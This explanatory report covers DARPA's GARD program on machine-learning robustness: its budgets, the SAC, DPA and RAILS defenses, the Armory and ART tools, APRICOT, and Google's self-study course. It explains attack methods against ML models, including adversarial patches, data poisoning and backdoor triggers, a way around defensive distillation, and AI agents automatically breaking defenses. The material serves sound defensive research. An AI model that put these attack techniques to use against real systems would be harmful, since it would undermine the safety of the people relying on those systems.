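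Alvaro Velasquez was probably a third GARD manager, but the evidence is indirect. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) attributes a description of GARD's aims to Velasquez and calls him "a program manager at the agency", which does not establish that he managed GARD. The description closely follows the opening sentence of the 2022 summary, except that "machine learning" has become "military learning", so the writer seems to have paraphrased DARPA's standard text instead of interviewing Velasquez. The simplest explanation is that by 2024 DARPA was publishing that text under his name, as it would if he had taken over from Draper.

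### The budget by year

Each year DARPA sends Congress a justification book that describes its programs and lists, for each one, the final amount for the previous fiscal year, the planned amount for the current year and the amount requested for the next. The federal fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2020 ran from October 2019 to September 2020.

GARD's first budget entry is in DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), the basic research section of the fiscal 2020 budget book (program element 0601101E), under the project for mathematics and computer science. This fits the formal call, in which DARPA had treated GARD as basic research. DARPA funded applied AI work, including neighboring programs such as Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy, through a separate element, 0602303E, described in its *Information & Communications Technology* (2019). GARD does not seem to have been in that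 element.

| Fiscal year | GARD, $ million | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | No funding |
| 2019 | 6.100 | Plan, midway through the year |
| 2020 | 17.244 | Request |
| 2021 | Missing | |
| 2022 | Missing | |
| 2023 | Missing | |
| 2024 | 10 | Request |
| 2025 | 0 | No request, because GARD was ending |

The last two rows come from DefenseScoop, which took them from later justification books. Three years in the middle are missing. They were probably the most expensive, because every team would have been working all year.

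The table does not show actual spending. Congress can grant less than DARPA requests, and DARPA can later move money between programs. In fiscal 2018, for example, the whole basic research element ended up with $403.4 million, $28.9 million (nearly 7%) below the figure in the previous budget. General cuts by Congress accounted for about half of the difference, and most of the rest went to small-business research programs that federal agencies must fund. The 2019 book does not show how later adjustments of this kind affected GARD. The final amount for fiscal 2020 would be in the fiscal 2022 book.

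The teams could have done little paid work in fiscal 2019, because proposals were due on April 11, less than six months before the fiscal year ended. But defense research money normally remains available for two years, so DARPA could have used the $6.1 million for 2019 to start the first awards in fiscal 2020. Four years from then would end in fiscal 2024, which agrees with the $10 million request for a final, partial year.

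DARPA planned to use the money in fiscal 2019 to identify the causes of vulnerability and develop ways to measure robustness. For fiscal 2020, it planned to develop methods and working defenses, as well as a testbed that would use challenge problems, simulated attacks and "open competitions". One sentence in the entry refers to techniques developed under "RAIAD", evidently a working name for GARD left over from an earlier draft.

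The figures in the table add up to $33.3 million. If DARPA's budget for each missing year was between the 2024 and 2020 requests, the total would be between $63 million and $85 million. This is a rough estimate, and the true total could be higher. Explainable AI, which was already under way, had $17.4 million in fiscal 2018, and DARPA requested $26.1 million for it in fiscal 2020. If GARD grew similarly, its total could have passed $100 million.

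Fifteen awards the size of Maryland's would total $46.5 million, which is below even the low estimate and leaves some money for the testbed, the evaluator and DARPA's own costs. This is only a rough check, because awards to a company leading a team, or to the builders of the testbed, may have been much larger.

GARD was an ordinary-sized program for DARPA. Its 2020 request was about 8% of the request for the mathematics and computer science project, and slightly more than the request for Machine Common Sense ($16.8 million), another AI program that first received money in fiscal 2019. Assured Autonomy, which dealt with the safety of vehicles and other autonomous systems that learn, was due to get $25.6 million. DARPA said it had invested more than $2 billion since 2018 through AI Next, its campaign to advance AI for national security, according to DefenseScoop. GARD's likely total is a few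 percent of that.

The $17.2 million requested for 2020 was substantial for academic research on adversarial examples. It would have funded 22 groups at Maryland's annual rate.

### Why some articles date GARD to 2022

DARPA (2019) published a notice about GARD on February 6, 2019, six days before the formal call for proposals, and requested money for it that March. Several accounts wrongly give GARD a later start. ClearanceJobs reported that DARPA announced the program in January 2022, and NDTV, an Indian news outlet, said the program had been investigating adversarial attacks since that year.

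The mistake probably goes back to a press release of December 21, 2021, in which DARPA (2021) announced that it was making GARD's testbed, datasets and other tools public. Four weeks later, Hunter (2022) described GARD itself as a new program in *DARPA Releases GARD Program to Help Strengthen AI Against Attacks*, a post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research in the United States. Later writers may have copied the date from that post or made the same mistake independently.

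The wrong date makes GARD look like two years of research instead of about four and leaves out its first budgets, including the $23.3 million DARPA planned or requested for fiscal 2019 and 2020. It also puts the program's start in the year ChatGPT appeared, but DARPA had chosen the problem and most of the teams well before then.

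## The defenses and theory that GARD teams produced

Acknowledgments in research papers are the best public guide to what GARD funded, and they include some partners missing from the official announcements. Liu, Levine and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland credit GARD by name in *Segment and Complete* (2021), which presents a defense for object detectors against adversarial patches. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi list the number of GARD's formal call, HR001119S0026, among the awards that supported their defense against poisoned training data.

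Other papers' links to GARD are less certain. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) acknowledges DARPA agreement HR00112020003 but does not name a program. Another theory paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020), credits GARD for the next award number, HR00112020004, so the first award probably came from GARD too. *RAILS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier modeled on the immune system, built at the University of Michigan under DARPA grant HR00112020011. GARD is the likely source of this grant as well, because its number is close to the other two and Siegelmann had used the immune system to explain GARD's goal.

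The evidence is weakest for *Robust Principles* (2023), by Peng, Xu and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Intel. Jason Martin, who led Intel's GARD team, co-wrote the paper, but it deals with image classifiers, whereas Intel had announced work on object detection.

### Finding a patch and covering it

An object detector draws boxes around objects in an image and labels them. It uses the surroundings to judge each object, so a patch in one corner can make the detector miss something on the other side. Liu and colleagues therefore remove the patch before the image reaches the detector, which they leave unchanged.

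Their system, SAC, first runs a small network called a segmenter, which marks each pixel as patch or background. They trained it on 55,000 images containing patches optimized against the detector. An attacker who knows about the segmenter could design a patch to evade it, so the researchers then trained the segmenter further on patches optimized to fool it. This stage needs no human labeling because the software places each patch, so its location is already known.

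The segmenter may still miss part of a patch, so a second step, shape completion, fills the gaps. If the patch is a square of known size, the algorithm masks every square of that size that differs from the segmenter's output by no more than a set fraction of the square's area. If the true patch is one of these squares, the mask covers all of it. When the size is unknown, the algorithm tries several. The system then blacks out the masked area and passes the image to the detector.

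Shape completion's guarantee holds only if the segmenter's error stays below the set fraction. Nobody has proved that it will, so SAC as a whole is not a certified defense.

To test SAC, Liu and colleagues let the attacker change the pixels inside a square without limit and optimized a new patch for each image with 200 steps of PGD. All the attacks used patches of 100 by 100 pixels. The test images were 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and 1,000 overhead images from the xView dataset. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

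| Images and defense | No attack | Attacker ignores the defense | Attacker targets the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, none | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| COCO, adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| COCO, JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| COCO, SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
| xView, none | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| xView, adversarial training | 22.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| xView, JPEG compression | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
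| xView, SAC | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

JPEG compression looks like a good defense against attackers who don't take it into account, but it is nearly worthless against those who do. SAC loses little effectiveness when attackers account for it. However, SAC's inventors also designed the attack used to test it, which they describe only as the strongest they found.

These figures are enough to calculate GARD's two scores, with detection scores in place of accuracy. With adversarial training as the standard defense and an attacker who targets each defense, SAC has a DFOM of 0.86 and a DIBD of 7.0 on COCO, and 0.77 and 8.8 on xView. Both results pass the Phase 2 targets for still images, but neither restores the 95% of lost performance that Phase 3 required. The DIBD depends heavily on the comparison. With JPEG as the standard defense and an attacker who ignores both defenses, it falls to 1.3 on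 COCO.

Most of SAC's robustness comes from training the segmenter against attacks on itself. Without that stage or shape completion, the COCO score under attack was 18.7, no better than adversarial training. Adding the stage raised the score to 40.5, and shape completion added another 3.5 points. Like adversarial training, SAC may therefore fail against a stronger attack than the one used in training.

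In the xView tests, SAC protected the detector less well when Liu and colleagues limited how far the attacker could change each pixel, which made the patches fainter. SAC still helped, and they suggest training the segmenter on fainter patches. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), which also cites the number of GARD's call, deals with physical attacks that people cannot see. These may be harder for a defense that looks for patches. The paper is a slightly surprising use of GARD money, since DARPA did not allow performers to develop new attacks.

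Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on 138 photographs of printed patches from the APRICOT dataset. The patches made the detector report the attacker's chosen object in 11 photographs (7.97%) without SAC and 3 (2.17%) with it. The patches had been made for other detectors, so most failed even without a defense. Because of this and the small sample, the test is weak evidence that SAC works in the physical world.

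Even so, SAC served GARD's aim of realistic scenarios better than the other work here. It covered object detection in overhead imagery, which the military cares about, and an attack that someone could carry out with a printer. The xView detector came from Armory, GARD's testbed.

### A guarantee against poisoned data

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) defends against poisoning by limiting how much of the system any one training image can affect. It divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and assigns each new image the class that gets the most votes from the k classifiers.

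The attacker may delete training images or insert new ones with any content and labels. Each insertion or deletion changes one part of the data, so it can change only one classifier's vote. At worst, that classifier switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two votes. A winner with a lead of L votes therefore still leads or ties after L/2 changes.

Ties need a rule. DPA gives each class a number and awards a tie to the lower one, so a winner needs one extra vote against any class with a lower number than its own. Write c for the winning class, n<sub>c</sub> for its votes and c′ for any other class. The number of changes the prediction is certain to survive is

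$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c' < c}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The term 𝟙 is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 15 classifiers vote on a traffic sign, with 9 votes for "stop", 5 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". If "stop" has the lowest number, the formula gives (9 − 5)/2 = 2. An attacker who inserts two images can at most force a 7–7 tie, which "stop" wins, but a third image could make it 6–8. If "speed limit" has the lowest number, it would win the 7–7 tie, so the formula gives (9 − 6)/2 = 1.5, which rounds down to 1. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so even in the first case the guarantee covers only one altered image.

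The argument fails if one new image can change more than one part. If DPA dealt images out in order, an image inserted at the front would move every later image to a different part. Levine and Feizi instead assign each image by the sum of its pixel values, which no other image can affect. They also sort the images and fix the random seeds, so that training twice on the same data produces the same classifier.

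The last column of the table below gives the number of changes an attacker can make while half of the test images provably keep their correct predictions.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote, no attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
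| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With more classifiers, an attacker has to change more votes, but each classifier trains on less data and makes more mistakes. Adding classifiers is worthwhile on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 makes the defense both less accurate and less robust. The defense tolerates nine changes to a training set of 50,000 images, which is little protection for a drop in clean accuracy to 70%, from about 95% for an ordinary network.

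The guarantee is much more useful if the attacker can change labels but not images, because every classifier can then learn visual features from all the images and only the labels need dividing. With 1,000 classifiers, this version classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and it guaranteed correct answers on half of them even with 392 training labels changed. The best earlier method tolerated 175 changed labels by the same measure. The assumption that attackers can't change images could suit an organization that collects its own photographs but hires outsiders to label them.

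DPA can also protect against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the same reasoning applies to a test image with a trigger, as long as the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data.

No new poisoning attack can break DPA's proven guarantee, so improving on DPA meant proving a stronger one. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) did so by splitting the data into smaller pieces and using each piece in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to make accurate predictions, no defense with N training examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. DPA can split N examples into N/n parts of size n and tolerate changes to nearly half of those parts. If the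 conjecture is right, DPA is already within a constant factor of the best possible defense, and better protection has to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

### A classifier modeled on the immune system

Both of these defenses deal with one kind of attack, whereas GARD asked for general defenses. RAILS was a more direct attempt at one. It copies the four stages that Wang and colleagues describe in the immune response: sensing an intruder, gathering a varied population of cells, breeding those that match the intruder best, and settling on a response.

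RAILS can first check whether a new image looks suspicious, although the main experiments skip this stage. It then finds the training images in each class that are most similar to the new one, as measured by the network's internal features. Every class starts with the same number of candidates, so if an attack makes the network classify a cat as a dog, the candidates still include cats. RAILS then mixes and randomly alters the candidates to produce offspring, keeps those that most resemble the input, and has the best matches vote on the class. The method relies on the hypothesis that an attacked image stays closer to its true class than the network's output suggests, so that offspring from the true class will match it best.

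Wang and colleagues tried eight attacks, including PGD, black-box attacks and an adversarial patch. PGD did the most damage. RAILS beat the other defenses they tested against PGD by at least 5.6 percentage points on MNIST, 12.5 on house numbers and 10.3 on CIFAR-10. They report no "appreciable loss of classification accuracy", but RAILS classified 82% of clean images correctly in their comparison, and the five-point gap between that and an adversarially trained network's 87.3% seems appreciable.

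A more serious problem is that RAILS may obfuscate gradients, like the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke, because it answers by selecting neighbors and running a random search. Wang and colleagues included one attack that they had customized, which is better than relying on standard attacks alone. But the defense needed testing by an expert who was trying to break it, and a margin of ten points under PGD does not show how it would have fared in such a test.

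RAILS also keeps some of its offspring as "memory" for later attacks, the feature that most resembles Siegelmann's description of GARD. When Wang and colleagues added memory equal to 5% of the training data, robustness rose by 2.3%. They ran only one cycle of this learning, so the experiment provides little evidence about a defense that keeps adapting for years.

### What the theorists proved

The theoretical work began before GARD. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), funded by NSF and a joint US-Israeli program, asked in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* when it is possible to learn a robust classifier at all.

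Their answer uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a plane, for example, can separate three well-placed points in every way but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. A classic theorem shows that a family can be learned from examples, whatever the distribution of the data, exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

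Montasser and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for learning when an attacker may alter the inputs. However, the learner may have to be "improper", meaning that it produces a classifier from outside the family, such as a majority vote of several members. They constructed a family with a VC dimension of only 1 in which every learner restricted to the family can fail, however much data it has. Adversarial training is restricted in this way because it picks one network from a family of networks. It is unknown whether the problem arises for real neural networks, because the family in the proof is artificial.

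The 2020 paper, probably under GARD, asked a more practical question: can someone who has only an ordinary learning algorithm use it to build a robust classifier? Montasser and colleagues showed that the answer is yes. In outline, their method has three steps:

1. List every version of each training example that the attacker could produce, with the correct label.
2. Run the ordinary learner repeatedly on samples from this list, each time giving more weight to the versions that earlier classifiers got wrong. This is boosting, a standard technique. It continues until at least 5/9 of the classifiers are right on every version.
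3. Draw a smaller group of classifiers at random, large enough that the share of correct votes on any version drops by less than 1/18. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, a majority is still right every time.

The number of training examples this requires does not depend on how many changes the attacker can make, but the number of times the learner must run grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of possible changes. They proved that for any method of this kind, the number of runs must grow at least logarithmically.

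This becomes demanding for images, which can be altered in a great many ways. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the attacker can move each by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are 17 options per value and about 10<sup>3,780</sup> altered versions of a single image. The square of that number's natural logarithm is about 76 million, so the method could require tens of millions of training runs. The list in the first step would also be too long to write out, though the paper describes a way to sample from it instead. The theorem also assumes that some classifier in the family makes no mistakes under attack, and no known network comes close to that on CIFAR-10.

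The 2019 result required a number of examples that could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues asked whether linear growth was possible and suggested looking at bagging, which trains many classifiers on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Omar Montasser settled the question in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026). A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) addressed the question of the best possible rate. GARD had ended by then, but it probably supported the line of research that led to these results.

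GARD's work on theory therefore produced lasting results, although not quite what Draper wanted when he complained that his field had no equivalent of a longer cryptographic key. The learning theorems establish how much data is enough in the worst case, but not how secure a particular network is. DPA comes closer to what he wanted, because its user can see how many poisoned images each prediction will withstand and how much accuracy is lost by using more classifiers.

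### The standard benchmark

Most research on evasion attacks concerned small changes to every pixel, and its usual leaderboard is RobustBench, which ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. A defense can happen to resist these four attacks but fail against others, so RobustBench also accepts results from outsiders whose attacks are stronger. It focuses on measured robustness and lists few defenses whose robustness has been proven.

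Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, the same limit that Mądry and colleagues used. Their network scored 45.8% against their own attack in 2017. The best entries from 2019 reached about 60%, and those from 2020 about 66%. *Robust Principles* took first place in 2023 with 71.07%, and entries from 2024 reached about 75%.

Peng and colleagues got their result by changing the network's design while keeping the usual adversarial training. They trained many networks of different proportions on ImageNet and found that deep, narrow ones resist attacks better. The best range for the average ratio of width to depth, across all stages but the last, was 7.5 to 13.5, compared with 32 for ResNet-50, a standard network. They also recommend shrinking the image less abruptly in the first layers, adding a component that reweights the network's channels, and replacing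 the usual activation function, which has a sharp corner, with a smooth one. The last change alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 30.6% to 34.1%, and its clean accuracy from 56.1% to 58.2%.

On ImageNet, with a limit of 4 steps out of 255, the full set of rules raised the accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-101, under AutoAttack from 39.8% to 46.3%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were only 1 to 3 points. Some earlier advice from CIFAR-10 was wrong on ImageNet. For example, researchers had reported that the reweighting component harms robustness, but Peng and colleagues found that it helps if it has enough capacity. This supports DARPA's view that small datasets had misled the field.

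The rules contributed little to the 2023 record, however. The second-place entry reached 70.69% with a conventional network of similar size and the same number of artificial training images, 50 million, so the new design added about 0.4 points. Much of the progress since 2017 came from more data and larger networks, which require computing time that a user with limited hardware may not have.

By GARD's measures, progress was substantial but well short of the goal. If an attack reduces an undefended network's accuracy from 95.2% to about zero, the 2023 record gives a DFOM of about 0.75, enough for Phase 2. Its DIBD against the Mądry network is about 1.6, enough only for Phase 1. Even at the 75% accuracy reached in 2024, one attacked image in four is misclassified, on a dataset of tiny images with ten classes.

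Clean accuracy improved too. The network that held the 2023 record classified 93.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the Mądry network, so robustness no longer meant losing eight points of clean accuracy. GARD had funded work on this problem from the start. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), which credits the program, gives each training image its own limit on the attacker's changes, so that images close to another class do not cause the network to make errors.

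The benchmark provides almost no evidence about GARD's first goal, a defense that works against whole classes of attack. Adversarial training, the method behind its leading entries, added only about four points against large patches in the COCO experiments. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021), from the same GARD award as SAC, tried to extend adversarial training to attacks not used in training. But a network trained to resist faint noise can still learn a backdoor, DPA does not protect against noise added after training, and SAC detects only patches. A user worried about all three would need three separate defenses, each of which would reduce accuracy or add computing time.

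## The open-source tools: Armory, ART and the shared datasets

DARPA's December 2021 public release contained four main resources. IBM's library, ART, supplies attacks and defenses, and Armory runs them on a model and records how well the model performs under attack. APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed adversarial patches, is one of the datasets Armory can load. Google's self-study repository contains defenses with known flaws for people to practice breaking.

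Draper told the Open Source Initiative that GARD aimed ART at developers of AI systems. Armory was for test and evaluation (T&E) groups, who may have to check a system that another company built.

### ART

IBM released ART in 2018, the year before DARPA announced GARD, so GARD adopted an existing library. IBM moved ART to LF AI, the Linux Foundation's AI group, in July 2020. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper said of ART that the program had "made it better".

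Researchers build models in PyTorch, TensorFlow and several other frameworks, and code that attacks a model in one framework will not run on a model in another. ART solves this by putting a standard wrapper around each model. An attack sends the wrapper an image and gets back a prediction or a gradient, whatever the framework. The library's technical paper, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), lists nine supported frameworks and describes how developers can combine defenses, for example by pairing adversarial training with a detector that checks each input.

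By April 2024 ART had 39 attack modules and 29 defense modules. It groups the defenses by where they act. Preprocessors alter the input, for example with JPEG compression. Trainers change how the model learns, and transformers modify a trained model. Postprocessors alter the model's output, and detectors flag suspicious data.

IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists four threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction (stealing a model by querying it) and inference (attacking the privacy of the training data). DARPA's GARD documents use "inference" to mean evasion, so ART's terminology can confuse readers who know those documents. GARD covered only evasion and poisoning.

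### One Armory run

The example in Armory's *Adversarial Robustness Test Bed* is a test on CIFAR-10. The user installs Armory, downloads a folder of example configuration files and types `armory run official_scenario_configs/cifar10_baseline.json`. The run then goes roughly as follows:

1. Armory reads the configuration file, which names the dataset, the model, any defense, the attack with its settings, and the measurements to record.
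2. It starts a Docker container, a packaged software environment with its own versions of every library. The user's working folder is available inside, so the test can use the user's own model and code.
3. It loads the dataset and the model, downloading them if necessary. Armory's repository stores checksums for its datasets, so two testers can confirm that they have identical data.
4. It attaches the defense, if there is one.
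5. The model classifies the clean images. The attack then alters them, and the model classifies the altered versions.
6. Armory saves the accuracy figures and the size of the attack's changes to an output folder, then removes the container.

The container is useful because research code stops working surprisingly fast. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of published defenses, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the code released with 211 papers and succeeded with 46. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries or missing documentation, and the researchers spent a few hours on each before giving up. Storing those defenses with their containers would have avoided much of this trouble.

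A tester can swap one attack or defense for another by editing one entry in the configuration file. To replace a one-step attack with PGD, for example, the tester changes only the attack's name and settings. This works because Armory's developers wrote every attack and defense as a version of the corresponding ART class, so they all accept the same inputs and return the same kinds of output.

Three runs are enough to compute GARD's two scores. A run without a defense gives N and P, a run with the standard defense gives B, and a run with the new defense gives M. Many test files in the Armory repository come in pairs, one marked "undefended" and one "defended".

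The repository also shows how the tests changed over seven rounds. The first four rounds included small datasets such as MNIST, along with satellite images, speech and video. The fifth added scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The sixth added simulated overhead views and poisoned audio, and the seventh added backdoors in object detectors. The triggers that testers could plant included a picture of bullet holes, a peace sign and the sound of a dog clicker.

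Some of the poisoning tests included two controls. A "perfect filter" removes exactly the poisoned examples, which no real defense could do reliably, and a "random filter" removes examples at random. Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time with no filter, 80% with the random filter and 2% with the perfect one. A new filter that lowers the rate to 75% has achieved very little, because it is 15 points better than no filter but only 5 points better than the random one. The testers also varied the amount of poison, from none up to a setting of 30% in the audio tests, which shows where a defense starts to fail.

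### What a score establishes

An Armory result is solid evidence of a model's failures. If an attack fools a model on 60 of 100 images, anyone can check the 60 altered images. For the other 40, we know only that this attack, with these settings, did not find a change that works. The model's accuracy on the 100 images against the best possible attacker is therefore at most 40%, and it could be zero.

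Draper hoped that test and evaluation groups, regulators and perhaps insurers could use Armory to measure how much risk they would take on with an AI system. But an upper limit on accuracy gives only a lower limit on risk, and an insurer mostly needs to know the upper limit on risk.

Repeating the test only reproduces the same overestimate, and only a stronger attack can expose it. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) reexamined nine defenses that do extra optimization on each new input, as RAILS does. Under careful testing, none was significantly better than an ordinary defense, and some weakened the model they were supposed to protect while making it slower.

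### APRICOT

MITRE built APRICOT because researchers had tested most physical attacks only in fairly controlled settings. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (*APRICOT*, 2019) optimized patches to make a detector report an object that was not there, using ten target objects such as an apple, a cat and a suitcase. For each target, they made a round and a square patch for each of three detectors, for a total of 60.

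A printed patch has to work from many distances and angles. The researchers therefore simulated these conditions during optimization, a technique called expectation over transformation. If p is the patch, x a background photograph, t a random change of position, size and rotation, y′ the target object and L the detector's loss, they looked for

$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(f(t(x,p)),\, y')\big]$$

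Here f is the detector and t(x, p) is the photograph with the transformed patch pasted in. Minimizing the average makes the detector report y′ under most conditions, rather than from only one view.

They printed the patches ten inches across on matte card. In summer 2019, 20 volunteers photographed them with cell phones in public places, indoors and outdoors. Each volunteer got three patches and had to visit at least five locations. Together the volunteers took 1,011 photographs. A typical patch filled about 2% of the picture, and the card was not flat in about a quarter of the photographs.

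The table gives the percentage of patches that fooled the detector they were made for. In the digital test, the researchers pasted the patches into ordinary photographs. A detector could report the attacker's chosen object or any object where the patch was.

| Detector | Chosen object, digital | Chosen object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
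| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Patches were much less effective when printed and photographed, but the photographed patches were also usually much smaller than the digital ones, which covered 5% to 25% of the image. Among patches covering less than 10% of the image, those made for Faster R-CNN produced the chosen object in 15% of photographs and 7% of digital images, so size explains much of the drop for that detector. Size does not explain all of it, because small patches still produced "any object" about half as often in photographs, in 41% compared with 80% of digital images.

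The "any object" figures should also be read with some caution. The detectors often labeled photographed patches as kites, umbrellas or frisbees, and Braunegg and colleagues suspect that bright colors caused the kite labels. A colorful sheet of card without an adversarial pattern might have produced some of the same errors.

Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to find the patches themselves, using artificial images with patches pasted in. On APRICOT's test photographs it reached an average precision of 94.3 out of 100, counting a detection as correct if it overlapped the patch reasonably well. A control detector, trained on patches of random noise with no attack in them, scored 93.6, so both had apparently learned to notice a gaudy square or circle that looked out of place. An attacker could probably evade them with a patch in more natural colors, as Braunegg and colleagues acknowledge.

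The same weakness affects any defense tested on APRICOT. The photographs are fixed, so the test cannot include a patch redesigned to beat the defense. DARPA said the dataset "lets users project things in 3D", but the 2019 paper describes only ordinary photographs with boxes drawn around the patches. DARPA may have been thinking of Dapricot, the later Armory dataset, in which testers can insert their own patches.

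APRICOT has still been useful for building defenses. Liu and colleagues, who tested SAC on it, had three people outline each patch pixel by pixel and released the outlines as APRICOT-Mask. The original dataset marked patches only with rectangular boxes, which are too crude for training a system to cut a patch out.

### The self-study repository

Google's repository, which Nicholas Carlini and Alex Kurakin published in 2020, is structured as a course. It contains defenses that DARPA called "test dummies", which are simplified versions of ideas from the literature with their flaws left in. Students try to break each one and learn why a standard attack can fail even against an ineffective defense.

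Defensive distillation, published in 2015, has a flaw of this general kind. A classifier produces a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Distillation divides the scores by a "temperature" T, for example 100, before this conversion during training, and the network compensates by learning scores about 100 times larger. The defender then removes the division before deploying the network. According to the course notes in *Class 3*, the average score was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

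Consider an image of a cat and a network with only two classes. With the usual loss L, the gradient with respect to the "dog" score is the probability the network gives to "dog":

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\text{dog}}} = p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,z_{\text{cat}}-z_{\text{dog}}}}$$

If an ordinary network scores the cat at 5 and the dog at 0, the gradient is about 0.007, which is still large enough for an attack to follow. The distilled network's scores are 500 and 0, so its gradient is about 10<sup>−217</sup>. Neural networks normally use a number format that cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about 10<sup>−45</sup>, so the gradient is rounded to exactly zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged and the defense gets a perfect score on the test.

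An attacker can fix this by dividing the scores by 100 again. Division by a positive number does not change which score is highest, so the network gives the same answers, but the gradient returns to 0.007. *Class 3* reports that an attack with this correction fooled the distilled network 96.4% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues later tested AI agents on 24 defenses from the repository and 51 implementations taken from real research code. They counted a defense as broken if the agent cut its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean inputs. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defenses, in one case reducing accuracy from 93% to 0.2%, but only 13% of the research implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the research implementations (11 of 51) but fewer of the course defenses (13 of 24).

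The gap suggests that the course teaches the principles well but leaves out much of the work of breaking real defenses. Real defenses include a thousand lines of irrelevant code and depend on old libraries, and no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow. A person who finished the course would probably find real defenses harder too, though nobody seems to have measured that.

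### A fixed library against an adaptive attacker

The distillation example is also the best argument against relying on a library. Even a flawless version of PGD in ART would make this worthless defense look effective, because the attack needs a correction specific to that defense.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how common such cases are. It breaks thirteen defenses that leading machine learning conferences had accepted, using attacks built for each one. The researchers studied each defense's source code to work out what might be stopping the usual attacks. They favored defenses that illustrated an idea clearly, but they did not drop any after seeing the results, so the thirteen were not selected for being easy to break. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

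Carlini and colleagues provide some evidence on what a library can contribute. They split the agent's job into four steps and counted how many of the 51 real defenses Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each:

| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable, so that it has a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out PGD | 11 |

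ART supplies the attacks in the last two steps. Most of the failures came earlier, and several of the later ones happened because the gradient existed but did not point in a useful direction. Once a one-step attack worked, PGD almost always worked too. A library therefore helps the tester mainly with the part of the job that was already fairly easy. Human experts will struggle with different things than a language model does, but Carlini and colleagues describe the second step as often the hardest for any attacker.

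The agents also weaken the 2020 claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because they automated some of them for $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. The agents used models from early 2025 or before, and AI has advanced so much since then that their low success rate on real code is probably out of date. A future testbed might reasonably include an agent that reads the defense and writes an attack for it.

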